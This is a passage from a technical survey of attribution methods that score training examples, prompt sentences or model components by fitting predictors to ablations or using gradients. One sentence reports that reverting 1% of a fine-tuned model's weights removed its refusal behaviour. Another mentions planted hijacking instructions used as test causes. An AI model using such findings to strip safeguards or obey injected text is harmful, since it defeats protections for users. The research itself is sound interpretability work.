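Ilyas and colleagues tested datamodels on new random halves of the training set. To average out training noise, they trained 100 networks on each half and compared the datamodel's prediction with the networks' mean margin. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation, was above 0.99. The correlation pools many pictures, so it partly reflects that some pictures are easier to classify than others regardless of the training set. But the linear relation also held for the individual pictures they plotted.

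Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder test, using removals unlike any in the fit. Each CIFAR-10 mask used for fitting had dropped 25,000 images at random. For the test, they removed between 10 and 1,280 images from the full training set, chosen for their relevance to one picture, for example the images with the highest scores. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

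They also used the scores to search for small sets of training images that a correct classification depended on. For a fifth of the 300 test pictures, removing fewer than 40 training images (0.08% of the training set) was enough to make networks misclassify the picture on average. The best alternative method needed to remove more than 600. Retraining without the selected images confirmed the estimate for over 90% of the pictures.

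Shah and colleagues calculated a correlation for each picture separately and then averaged them, so differences between easy and hard pictures couldn't raise the result. The average was 0.74 for the small CIFAR-10 network and 0.65 for the larger ImageNet network. These figures are lower than the one for datamodels, but they were calculated too differently to compare directly. A correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variance in a picture's measured margins unexplained. The trained network is fixed, so the remaining error can't come from training noise and must come from interactions between filters or from having too few masks. Using a fifth of the masks lowered the correlation for the CIFAR-10 network only from about 0.7 to 0.65, which suggests that interactions cause much of the error there.

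Accuracy also varied between language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components and measured its average margin on short stories. When they zeroed 2.5% of the components, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with the measurements. They divided Phi-2, a later model, into blocks of ten weight vectors and tested it on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The average correlation in that test was 0.66.

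Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets and one news summarisation dataset. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative at predicting the effects of random deletions and at finding the most influential sentences, and more ablations could improve it further. In tests where the cause was known because an instruction had been planted in the text to hijack the response, it ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. This test is easier, though, because finding one strong cause requires less accurate scores than predicting the effect of an arbitrary deletion.

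### Why sparsity reduces the number of measurements

A predictor for 98 sentences has 99 unknowns, one score per sentence and the base. Ordinary regression needs at least 99 measurements to determine them, and with only 32, infinitely many sets of scores fit perfectly. The lasso chooses among them by penalizing large scores and setting most scores to zero. It can find the right scores if the response depends on only a few sentences, a property called sparsity.

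A few masks can be enough if, for example, only one of the 98 sentences matters. The output will then be high for the masks that keep that sentence and low for the rest. Seven masks allow 128 patterns of presence and absence, enough to give each sentence its own, so the pattern of high and low outputs identifies the sentence that matters. Each mask tests about half of the sentences at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate ablation for each.

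More masks are needed when several sentences matter and the fit has some error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a standard result that about $k \log n$ random masks are enough, up to a constant factor, where $n$ is the number of sentences and $k$ the number that matter. Lengthening the text tenfold, to 980 sentences, would raise $\log n$ by only half, while doubling the number of relevant sentences would double the number of masks needed. The result requires masks that are random in a well-behaved way, which researchers can ensure because they design the masks.

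For sentences in a prompt, the evidence for sparsity is fairly direct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time and counted it as relevant if the probability of a generated statement changed by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this standard, even in long texts, and the lasso accurately predicted the effects of unseen deletions from far fewer ablations than ordinary least squares needed. But this test would miss a fact that the text states twice, so the count may be somewhat too low. Sparsity is also less plausible for smaller units. Predictions were less accurate when the units were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on many words, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

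Datamodels had more masks than training images, so the regression had a unique solution even without a penalty. The penalty still helped, because an unpenalised fit adjusts 50,000 scores to the noise in individual training runs. An unpenalised fit to 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000. The smaller fit had only one measurement for every five training images, so its success is good evidence that an image's margin depends mostly on a small part of the training set. The training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, also tended to look like the image whose margin was being predicted.

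There is less reason to expect sparsity among components, since every picture passes through every layer. Shah and colleagues didn't have to rely on sparsity, because they measured more masks than there were components. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does use the elastic net, a penalty that favours sparse scores and combines the lasso's penalty with one on the squared scores. For each example, it ablates the model 10,000 times, disabling 75% of the attention heads each time.

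### Why a sum can predict a non-linear network

An additive predictor assumes only that the effects of removing units roughly add up, not that the network is linear in pixels or weights. The network can process a sentence in a complicated way, as long as the sentence contributes about the same amount to the output whichever other sentences are present.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) characterizes the exact error of the best additive predictor for masks that keep each training example independently with a fixed probability. Any function of such masks is a sum of a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole set. The best additive predictor consists of the constant and the single-example terms, so its error comes entirely from the terms for pairs and larger groups. The predictor therefore works well when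 those terms are small. The theorem doesn't explain why they should be small for a neural network.

Part of the explanation is probably that random masks are more alike than they seem. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of horses, and a random half of the training set nearly always contains close to 2,500 of them, typically within about 34. The relation between the number of horses and the margin may be strongly curved overall, but it will look almost straight over such a narrow range. If so, accuracy should fall on masks further from those used in the fit. COAR's accuracy did fall, though slowly. The scores for the small CIFAR-10 network, fitted with 10% of the filters zeroed, had a correlation of 0.74 with the measurements at that level, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. The success of datamodels on targeted removals is more surprising, because those removals were far from any mask used in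 the fit, so the narrow range can't explain it.

The scale of the output also affects how well an additive predictor fits. If deleting either of two sentences cuts a small probability to a tenth of its value, and deleting both cuts it to a hundredth, the effects multiply. They add on a logarithmic scale, and the logit is almost the same as the logarithm when the probability is small. ContextCite predicts the logit, so its additive predictor can capture this common kind of interaction.

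The correlation can be high even when there is a strong interaction. In the example of the two sentences that state the same fact, the best additive predictor has a base of 0.25 and two scores of 0.5. Its predictions are off by 0.25 on all four masks, but they still have a correlation of 0.82 with the outputs.

### Scores carried over without refitting

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four component-scoring methods that don't use regression, taking each method's scores as the coefficients of an additive predictor. One method uses each component's leave-one-out effect, and another, gradient-times-parameter, approximates that effect using gradients. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt integrated gradients, an input attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

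COAR was the most accurate for all three networks, and the two methods adapted from input attribution had low correlations on all of them. On the larger ImageNet network, with 5% of the filters zeroed, leave-one-out was the best of the four other methods, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with COAR's 0.65. COAR used over four times as many forward passes as leave-one-out, which needs about one for each of the 22,720 filters. But COAR was still ahead with a fifth of its masks, or 20,000 passes, so the extra computation doesn't explain its lead.

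The two adapted methods describe how the output builds up between a baseline input and the real one. Their calculation never sets a filter's weights to zero, so their poor results here don't mean that they fail at their original purpose. Leave-one-out uses the right removal rule but still lost about half of the correlation. It lacks information about removing many components together, so in the two-sentence example it would score both sentences at 0 and predict no change even when both are removed. Much of the difficulty in carrying a score over to another test therefore comes from the number of units removed, and would arise even between two tests on the same network. Fitted scores have a milder version of this problem. Scores that Shah and colleagues fitted with 5% of the ImageNet filters zeroed did better on small ablations, while scores fitted at 10% did better on large ones.

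A similar problem appears with prompts. One simple method scores a sentence by its average attention weight across the model's heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The regression procedure transferred from training examples to components and prompts with few changes because researchers measured new ablations for each use. Scores taken from elsewhere were not based on such measurements, so their success depended on whether they happened to match the new question.

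### What work in 2025 and 2026 has kept and replaced

For training data, the main change has been in how researchers obtain the measurements. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists retraining on random subsets as one of several families of methods, along with approximations that use gradients or follow the course of training. Retraining is also still used to test attribution methods, including those that involve no retraining. The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method's scores predict the ranking of outputs from models retrained on random subsets.

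*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random subsets and the lasso but simulates the retraining. It freezes a language model and, for each subset, learns a small adjustment that uses the model's internal activations to shift its predictions. It trains each adjustment to improve predictions on the examples in its subset without changing predictions on other examples. Applying each adjustment to a new text gives one simulated measurement per subset, and the lasso turns these measurements into scores for individual examples.

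Their largest test had about 11.4 million training examples and only 1,000 subsets. If around 50 examples matter for a given output, $k \log(n/k)$ comes to about 617. This again leaves out a constant factor, so 1,000 subsets are plausibly enough, but not guaranteed to be. Unlike the masks used for datamodels, these masks include each example in a fixed number of subsets. Switching to independent random choices for each example made the scores less accurate.

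Training also rewards the adjustments for having effects that add up across examples. A good linear fit to the simulated measurements is therefore partly a result of this training, and is weak evidence about real retraining. The linear datamodeling score is better evidence. On language-model pre-training, Dagli and colleagues report that their method scored higher than every competing method they tested and was more than 12 times faster than the strongest one.

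Other work changes the predictor. *SPEX* (2025) adds terms for groups of input units, and *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear function when the units are whole training tasks. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues still learn from random ablations, but they fit one set of coefficients and reuse it on new prompts, whereas ContextCite fits new coefficients for each response.

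Liaw and colleagues estimate leave-one-out effects from derivatives of the model's output instead of fitting a regression. They argue that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of a prompt interact non-linearly. The number of model evaluations their method needs depends on the permitted error and does not grow with prompt length. Its accuracy guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning that the higher-order terms in a series expansion of its output shrink fast enough. In experiments on a language model with about a billion parameters, they found that the terms shrank in this way and the estimates were accurate. The guarantee also covers only the removal of one unit at a time, while ContextCite is meant to predict a wider set of counterfactuals. ContextCite has no guarantee in advance, but its users can hold out a few ablations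 and use them to check the predictions for the response they care about.

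## Can a predictor be reused across examples or learned on a smaller model?

A fitted regression describes one output. The scores that ContextCite fits for one prompt don't apply to a prompt made of different sentences. A model's components stay the same across inputs, but their effects change, so COAR has to repeat its ablations for every image. Datamodels can reuse the same trained networks across examples, but training a large language model 300,000 times is infeasible.

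Researchers have tried two ways to reduce the compute that ablations require. They can train a function on the results of many ablations so that it scores new cases without further ablation, or they can run the ablations on a smaller model and assume that the large one would respond similarly.

### Predicting the effect of deletion from attention

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train such a function for language models and call the method AT2. It uses attention weights, which the model already computes when generating a response. Simply averaging the weights over all heads worked poorly for Phi-3-mini, possibly because heads have different roles. For example, when a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attends to the three distances given in the text, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

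AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient. The score of unit $i$ is

$w_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{h,i}$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to unit $i$, summed over the unit's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose one head puts weights of 0.30 and 0.05 on two sentences, and another puts 0.10 and 0.40 on them. Average attention ranks the second sentence slightly higher, at 0.225 against 0.20. If the heads' coefficients are 5 and 0.5, the scores are 1.55 and 0.45, and the first sentence comes out well ahead.

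Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples, running 32 random ablations on each and blocking all attention to the removed tokens. They started from equal coefficients, which amounts to average attention, and adjusted them to raise the correlation between the predicted and measured logits within each example. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 responses at 32 passes each. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

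Because the training rewards correlation, the scores have no fixed scale. They predict which of two deletions will hurt the response more, and roughly by what ratio, but not how far the logit will fall. To predict the size of the drop, a user has to run a few ablations to set the scale and the base.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It did about as well as regressions fitted separately to each response with many ablations, and better than average attention or a gradient method. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and those trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

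The results were similar for intermediate reasoning, which some models write out before they answer. The model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and the units were parts of its reasoning and any background text. These ablations hide a sentence of the reasoning but leave later sentences unchanged, so if the model restates a conclusion before answering, the sentence where it first reached that conclusion may get little credit.

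AT2's scores also improved answers on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones. The model answered once with all the passages, AT2 scored them, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Over 4,000 questions, this increased word overlap with the correct answers more than pruning with average attention or a 32-ablation regression did. With only about ten passages per question, 32 ablations should have been enough for a reasonable regression. AT2's advantage may come from pooling the ablations of many examples, which averages out interactions that can distort a single small fit. However, AT2 learned its coefficients for this experiment from HotpotQA's own training questions, so the result doesn't test transfer to a new task.

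AT2 has two limitations that more training examples would not remove. Attention weights don't capture interactions between tokens, and they reflect the model's whole prediction, not just the word it picks. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 will probably attend to evidence for both, so AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when the model writes "cat". The coefficients are also specific to one model, and the AT2 page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) offers separate trained versions for several popular models.

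### The same recipe for images and training examples

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply the recipe to models that reason about pictures. Their method, vStream, groups the parts of an image into regions, typically 16 to 128, and fits one weight per attention head. Like AT2, it uses 2,000 training examples with 32 masks each. Training takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The table shows averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the four models they tested. The drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the five top-ranked regions.

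| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM, based on intermediate activations | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

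vStream matches the best of the slower methods at about a hundredth of the time. The 0.31 for random scores looks odd, since random scores should predict nothing. The likely reason is that the random scores are all positive, so a mask that keeps more regions gets a higher total, and keeping more of the picture usually also makes the original response more probable. On this test, a method gets about 0.3 merely for counting regions.

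Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, but they want to expose reasoning that has no basis in the picture. Attention may behave differently in those cases than in the training examples, so high average accuracy doesn't show whether the scores can be trusted there.

For training data, the learned function can be a model that reads an example and estimates its influence. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes MATES, by Yu and others, which measures the influence of some examples directly and trains a small model to predict influence from them. MATES keeps updating the small model because different examples help a language model at different stages of training. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) is closer to AT2, since it learns how much weight to give different parameters when scoring training examples.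 In a test on Llama3-8B, the researchers took the top-ranked example for each of 500 texts, trained the model on it for one more step and measured how much more probable the text became. The increase was larger when the examples were ranked with learned weights than with equal weights. This test measures the effect of seeing an example once more, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it.

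### One ranking of components for a whole task

Every input passes through the same components, so a reusable component attribution can be a fixed list of scores. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn one list per task. For each number $k$, the method should identify the best $k$ components to keep, and each smaller set should fit inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name.

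Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and turns the scores $s_i$ into a soft mask:

$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$. Three components with scores 2, 0 and −2 get mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. A component with a value of 0.71 passes on 71% of its normal activation, mixed with 29% of its activation on a matched input that has a different answer. The model then runs with this mixture, and gradient descent changes the scores to reduce the loss. Over many steps, training minimises the expected loss over budgets and inputs:

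$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[L(M(x; \alpha^{(k)}))\big]$

Here $M(x; \alpha^{(k)})$ is the model's output on input $x$ under the mask for budget $k$. Drawing $k$ at random lets one training run cover every budget. Earlier mask-learning methods needed a separate run for each level of sparsity, and sweeping over those levels took about 50 times as much compute.

The result is an ordering, not an additive predictor. The sum of the scores doesn't estimate any output, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing because $c_k$ cancels it.

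Arora and colleagues tested the ordering on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the others with their activations on the matched input. It then measures the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the matched input's answer, compares this gap with the intact model's, and averages the result over budgets. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 when ranking the connections between components, while the runner-up on the public leaderboard scored 1.95.

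An ordering that reproduced the intact model's gap at every budget would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the reduced models favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the intact model did. Training rewarded a large gap, and one way to get it is to rank last the components that work against the correct answer. Such a ranking is informative about the components, but it doesn't reproduce the model's normal behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the gap has no upper limit, and they also measure how often models reduced to a few components still favoured the correct answer. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component.

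The ordering from one task also worked on some other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the orderings for subtraction, addition and calculating with months all placed the same two attention heads near the top. The more strongly two tasks' scores correlated, the better one task's ordering worked on the other.

The same training can score weights by mixing a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning instead of its activations. In one test, returning 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights to their values before fine-tuning removed its tendency to refuse requests and left most of its other abilities intact.

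A fixed list of components doesn't show which ones mattered for a particular input. Arora and colleagues suggest training a function to score components for each example, as AT2 does for text, but leave this to future work.

### Measuring the influence of training data on a smaller model

A small model can stand in for a large one only if the two have the same units. Two models can share training examples or input sentences, but an attention head in one usually has no obvious counterpart in the other. Using a smaller model therefore suits data and input attribution much better than component attribution.

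Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, began with whole datasets. They trained language models of several sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses on six test sets. Changes in training data that raised a small model's loss usually also raised the loss of their largest model, which had 760 million parameters. The agreement was strong even for models trained with 175 times less compute. At 370 times less, it remained strong on four test sets but was weaker on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing, because their losses still rose and fell with the large model's.

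Another experiment tested whether scores for individual training examples, computed on a small image classifier, could predict the outputs of a wider one. The scores came from TRAK, a gradient-based method, and the predictions were checked against the largest network's outputs after retraining on random subsets. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score was 0.21 when the largest network supplied the TRAK scores and never fell below 0.19, even for networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, prediction accuracy fell sharply only beyond a 1,000-fold difference in size.

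The loss is small, but the baseline is only 0.21, and scores that predict so little about the large network have little accuracy to lose. Khaddaj and colleagues say current estimators and training noise keep the baseline low, and they warn that better estimators might depend more on model size.

Choosing training data is a more practical test. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text gave much better results than random text, and the benefit held until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. They estimate that computing scores with a 125-million-parameter proxy takes about a sixth as much compute as with the large model.

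Small and large models can also rank datasets differently because of how they were trained. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web-text dataset with a version that had more near-duplicates removed. A small GPT-2 model did better when trained on the original at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, but better on the other version at a slightly higher rate. They suggest that the effect of tiny updates depends mostly on whether the dataset pushes the model in a useful direction, while the effect of larger updates also depends on the curvature of the loss. When they cut the small model's learning rate by a factor of at least 30, its ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with that of a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset.

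*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that proxy models of a different scale from the target remain effective if their general architecture is similar. Even randomly initialised language models gave scores with meaningful patterns. Part of the agreement between models may therefore come from similarities between the examples themselves, which any network of that type would pick up before training.

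### Measuring the influence of a prompt on a smaller model

Comparing a proxy with the real target is much easier for prompts, since each measurement is a forward pass. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates the leave-one-out effects of prompt sentences on responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It gives the large model's response to a smaller Llama model and measures how much deleting each sentence lowers the probability the smaller model assigns to that response. On HotpotQA, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's when the proxy had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

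Small errors matter less if the proxy only narrows the search. Liu and colleagues also use the proxy to discard most sentences, then measure the rest on the large model. HotpotQA prompts average 41 sentences. Keeping the ten that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest retained 85% of the sentences with exceptionally large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Another shortcut deletes whole paragraphs first and examines sentences only in the most influential ones. It relies on the effect of deleting a paragraph being roughly the sum of the separate effects of deleting its sentences. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. A third shortcut saves the model's intermediate results for the text before each deletion, which made the calculation about 1.6 times faster and barely changed the scores. Combining such shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster.

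The combined method lost some fidelity, but the loss was smaller when Liu and colleagues compared it with people's judgements. They used HotpotQA, which marks the sentences a person would need to answer each question. At a 300-fold speedup, the method agreed with these marks only 10% less than exact leave-one-out scores did. The fast methods also agreed better with the marks than with the large model's own scores. A proxy may therefore be best at finding the evidence that any competent reader would use. It would then be least reliable when the large model has misread its prompt, which is when a user most needs to know what the model relied on.

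Proxies from another model family, such as Mistral for Llama, were somewhat less accurate. Liu and colleagues also advise removing duplicate text first, because leave-one-out scores miss repeated facts regardless of model size.

### How held-out ablations would expose a failure

AT2 assumes that a head's attention is related to the effect of a deletion in the same way in a new prompt as in the training examples. A user can check this by running a few dozen random deletions on the new prompt, fitting a regression to some of them and comparing how well it and AT2 predict the rest. If only AT2 predicts badly, its coefficients don't suit the prompt. If both predict badly, the cause may be interactions that no additive predictor can capture, or too few deletions for the regression.

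Using one ordering of components for every input to a task relies on the assumption that the inputs depend on much the same parts of the model. If a tenth of the inputs depend on different heads, the average loss may look acceptable even though the model fails on nearly all of that tenth, so the results for held-out inputs need checking one by one.

Using a small model as a proxy for a large one in prompt attribution assumes that both depend on the same sentences. If the small model's scores predict the effects of deleting sentences well on that model but badly on the large one, the two models use the text differently. The test set should include prompts that the large model answers wrongly, since on easy questions the scores could transfer just because both models rely on the same obvious evidence.

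The equivalent check for training data requires retraining the large model on random subsets, which the proxy was meant to avoid. Khaddaj and colleagues could run their language-model comparisons only up to 760 million parameters, the largest size they had the compute to train. For bigger models, researchers can measure how quickly agreement falls as the size gap grows among models they can retrain, but they have to assume that the trend continues. They also need scores computed on the larger model itself for comparison. Scores from the largest ImageNet network reached only 0.21, which shows that most of the shortfall in a proxy's 0.19 has causes other than poor transfer.

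## When can gradients stand in for actual ablations?

Fitting a predictor to measured ablations can take anything from dozens of forward passes to hundreds of thousands of training runs. Gradients give an estimate with less compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, works backwards through a calculation to find how fast the output would change with each number in it. This takes a few times as much compute as a forward pass. If each unit's mask entry can vary smoothly from 1 to 0, one backward pass gives the initial rate at which the output changes as each unit is removed. The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate until the unit is gone.

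### A straight line from the intact state

Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the mask that keeps every unit. Near that mask, calculus gives the approximation

$f(v) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) - \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-v_i)\,w_i, \qquad w_i = \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}(\mathbf{1})$

If we ablate only unit $i$, every other term in the sum is zero and the predicted fall in the output is $w_i$. If we ablate several units, the predicted fall is the sum of their scores. This is the additive predictor again, with scores from a derivative instead of a regression.

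Unlike an actual ablation, the derivative requires us to define what mask values between 0 and 1 do to a component. Suppose one researcher multiplies a component's activation by $v_i$ and another multiplies it by $v_i^2$. Both leave the component unchanged at $v_i = 1$ and zero it at $v_i = 0$, so their ablations agree. But $v_i^2$ changes twice as fast as $v_i$ near 1, so the second researcher's gradient score is twice as large. The choice of how to define partial removal therefore limits how well a gradient can estimate the effect of full removal.

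For inputs, let $F$ be the model's output as a function of the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that make up the input, and let removal mean replacing $x_i$ with a baseline value $x_i'$. If the mask slides each number in a straight line between the two, the score is

$w_i = (x_i - x_i')\,\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$

Multiplying the gradient by the distance to the baseline estimates the effect of the whole replacement. When the baseline is zero, this method is called gradient times input.

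Attribution patching applies the same formula to components, with the component's activation $a_i$ in place of $x_i$ and the replacement activation $r_i$ in place of $x_i'$. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the components, whereas measuring their leave-one-out effects takes a forward pass for each. Shah and colleagues compared COAR with gradient-times-parameter scores, which apply the formula to weights set to zero.

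Training examples need a longer derivation, because the output depends on them only through the parameters $\theta$ that training produces. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$, and suppose that training finds the parameters that minimise the weighted average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j L_j(\theta)$. At a minimum the slope is zero:

$\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_j v_j \nabla L_j(\theta) = 0$

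If $v_i$ changes slightly, the parameters have to move so that the slope is zero again. Differentiating the equation with respect to $v_i$ shows how far they move, and the chain rule then gives the effect on the output:

$\dfrac{\partial \theta}{\partial v_i} = -\dfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = -\dfrac{1}{n}\nabla F(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$

This is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Each entry describes how the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. The less the loss curves, the further the parameters have to move to bring the slope back to zero. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts the slope into that distance.

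For example, if we fit a single parameter $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, with half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The influence score of the last example is $(10-4)/4 = 1.5$, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall to 2.5 without it. The actual value is 2, the mean of the other three numbers. The formula underestimates the drop by a quarter because one example is a large share of a dataset of four. With 50,000 examples, the same kind of error would be negligible.

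| Kind | What slides as $v_i$ goes from 1 to 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The part moves to its baseline value | $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ |
| Component | The activation moves to its replacement | $(a_i - r_i)\,\partial F/\partial a_i$ |
| Data | The example's loss loses its weight, and the parameters move to the new minimum | $-\frac{1}{n}\nabla F^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_i$ |

Only the data row contains a Hessian, because the parameters adjust only when the training data changes. When a researcher greys out an image patch or replaces an activation, the output is an explicit function of what changed, so the chain rule is enough to compute the gradient. Removing a training example changes the training objective, so its effect depends on the parameters that minimize the new objective.

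### The trouble with the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For ten million parameters, which is small for a current model, that is 100 trillion entries. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) estimate that forming such a matrix takes about $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$.

The inverse Hessian may not exist, either. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural network training usually stops short of such a minimum, at a point where the loss may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. The usual fix, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe, is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's output as linear in its parameters and has no downward curvature, and to add a small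 positive number along the diagonal so that the inverse exists.

Nobody forms even this matrix in full for a large network. An algorithm called LiSSA estimates the product of its inverse and a gradient through repeated small corrections, often thousands. EK-FAC instead treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC makes a significantly smaller error than LiSSA in large models. Their derivation favors EK-FAC by assuming that its directions of curvature are right and only their sizes are wrong. It also measures the error against the repaired matrix, and even a perfect solution to that problem could poorly predict what retraining would do. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier studies that found such discrepancies in deep networks.

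### From TRAK to differentiating a whole training run

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoids the network's Hessian by replacing the network with a simpler model. Near its trained parameters, a network behaves roughly like a linear function of those parameters, so each training example can be described by its gradient, which has one number per parameter. A random projection shrinks the gradient to a manageable length. The simpler model is then a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good approximation to leave-one-out effects since 1981. That approximation is the influence function with a correction for the removed example's own share of the curvature. In the example of the four numbers, the equivalent correction divides 1.5 by 3/4 and gives exactly 2.

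On CIFAR-10 and a language task, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained models instead of thousands, and run 100 to 1,000 times faster. It was also much more accurate than earlier influence-function methods of similar speed. But TRAK approximates the network with a linear model, and it scored low in Khaddaj and colleagues' ImageNet test.

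MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, drops the stand-in and differentiates the training run itself. In the simplest case, where each step uses one example and the learning rate is part of the loss, training consists of the updates

$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - v_t\,\nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1})$

Changing $v_t$ alters update $t$ and every later update, since each later one starts from slightly different parameters. The chain rule can track both effects to the end of training. This calculation uses the curvature of the loss one step at a time, so it doesn't require inverting a matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum.

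Backpropagating through an entire training run is difficult in practice because it needs the run's intermediate values in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the software has to recompute some. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an efficient algorithm for computing these "metagradients" and a way to make training smooth enough for them to be useful. Without that smoothness, small weight changes can cause the erratic responses that Ilyas and Engstrom warn about. One cause is Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When the estimate is close to zero, the division magnifies tiny differences, and adding a larger constant to the divisor prevents this.

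Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's estimates of the effect of removing data are nearly optimal. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, calls it the strongest result among additive methods and says that it computes counterfactuals exactly if effects are additive. On that reading, MAGIC avoids the approximations in TRAK and the influence function, and its remaining error comes from treating effects as linear. The backward pass starts from one output, so explaining a different output takes another pass through training. MAGIC's smoother training routine may also produce a somewhat different model than ordinary training would.

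### Saturation, and the average along a path

An exact derivative can still badly mispredict the effect of an ablation. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999, which is a logit of about 7, and one sentence of the prompt contributes 10 to that logit. The probability curve is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that deleting the sentence will lower the probability by about 0.009. In fact the logit falls to −3 and the probability to 0.05. The output is saturated, meaning that a small drop in the logit barely changes the probability. Explaining the logit instead fixes the problem in this example, because the gradient predicts the change in the logit exactly.

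A change of scale doesn't help when the saturation comes from redundancy. Take again the two sentences that state the same fact, with an output of 1 if either remains. A smooth version of that output is

$f(v) = v_1 + v_2 - v_1v_2$

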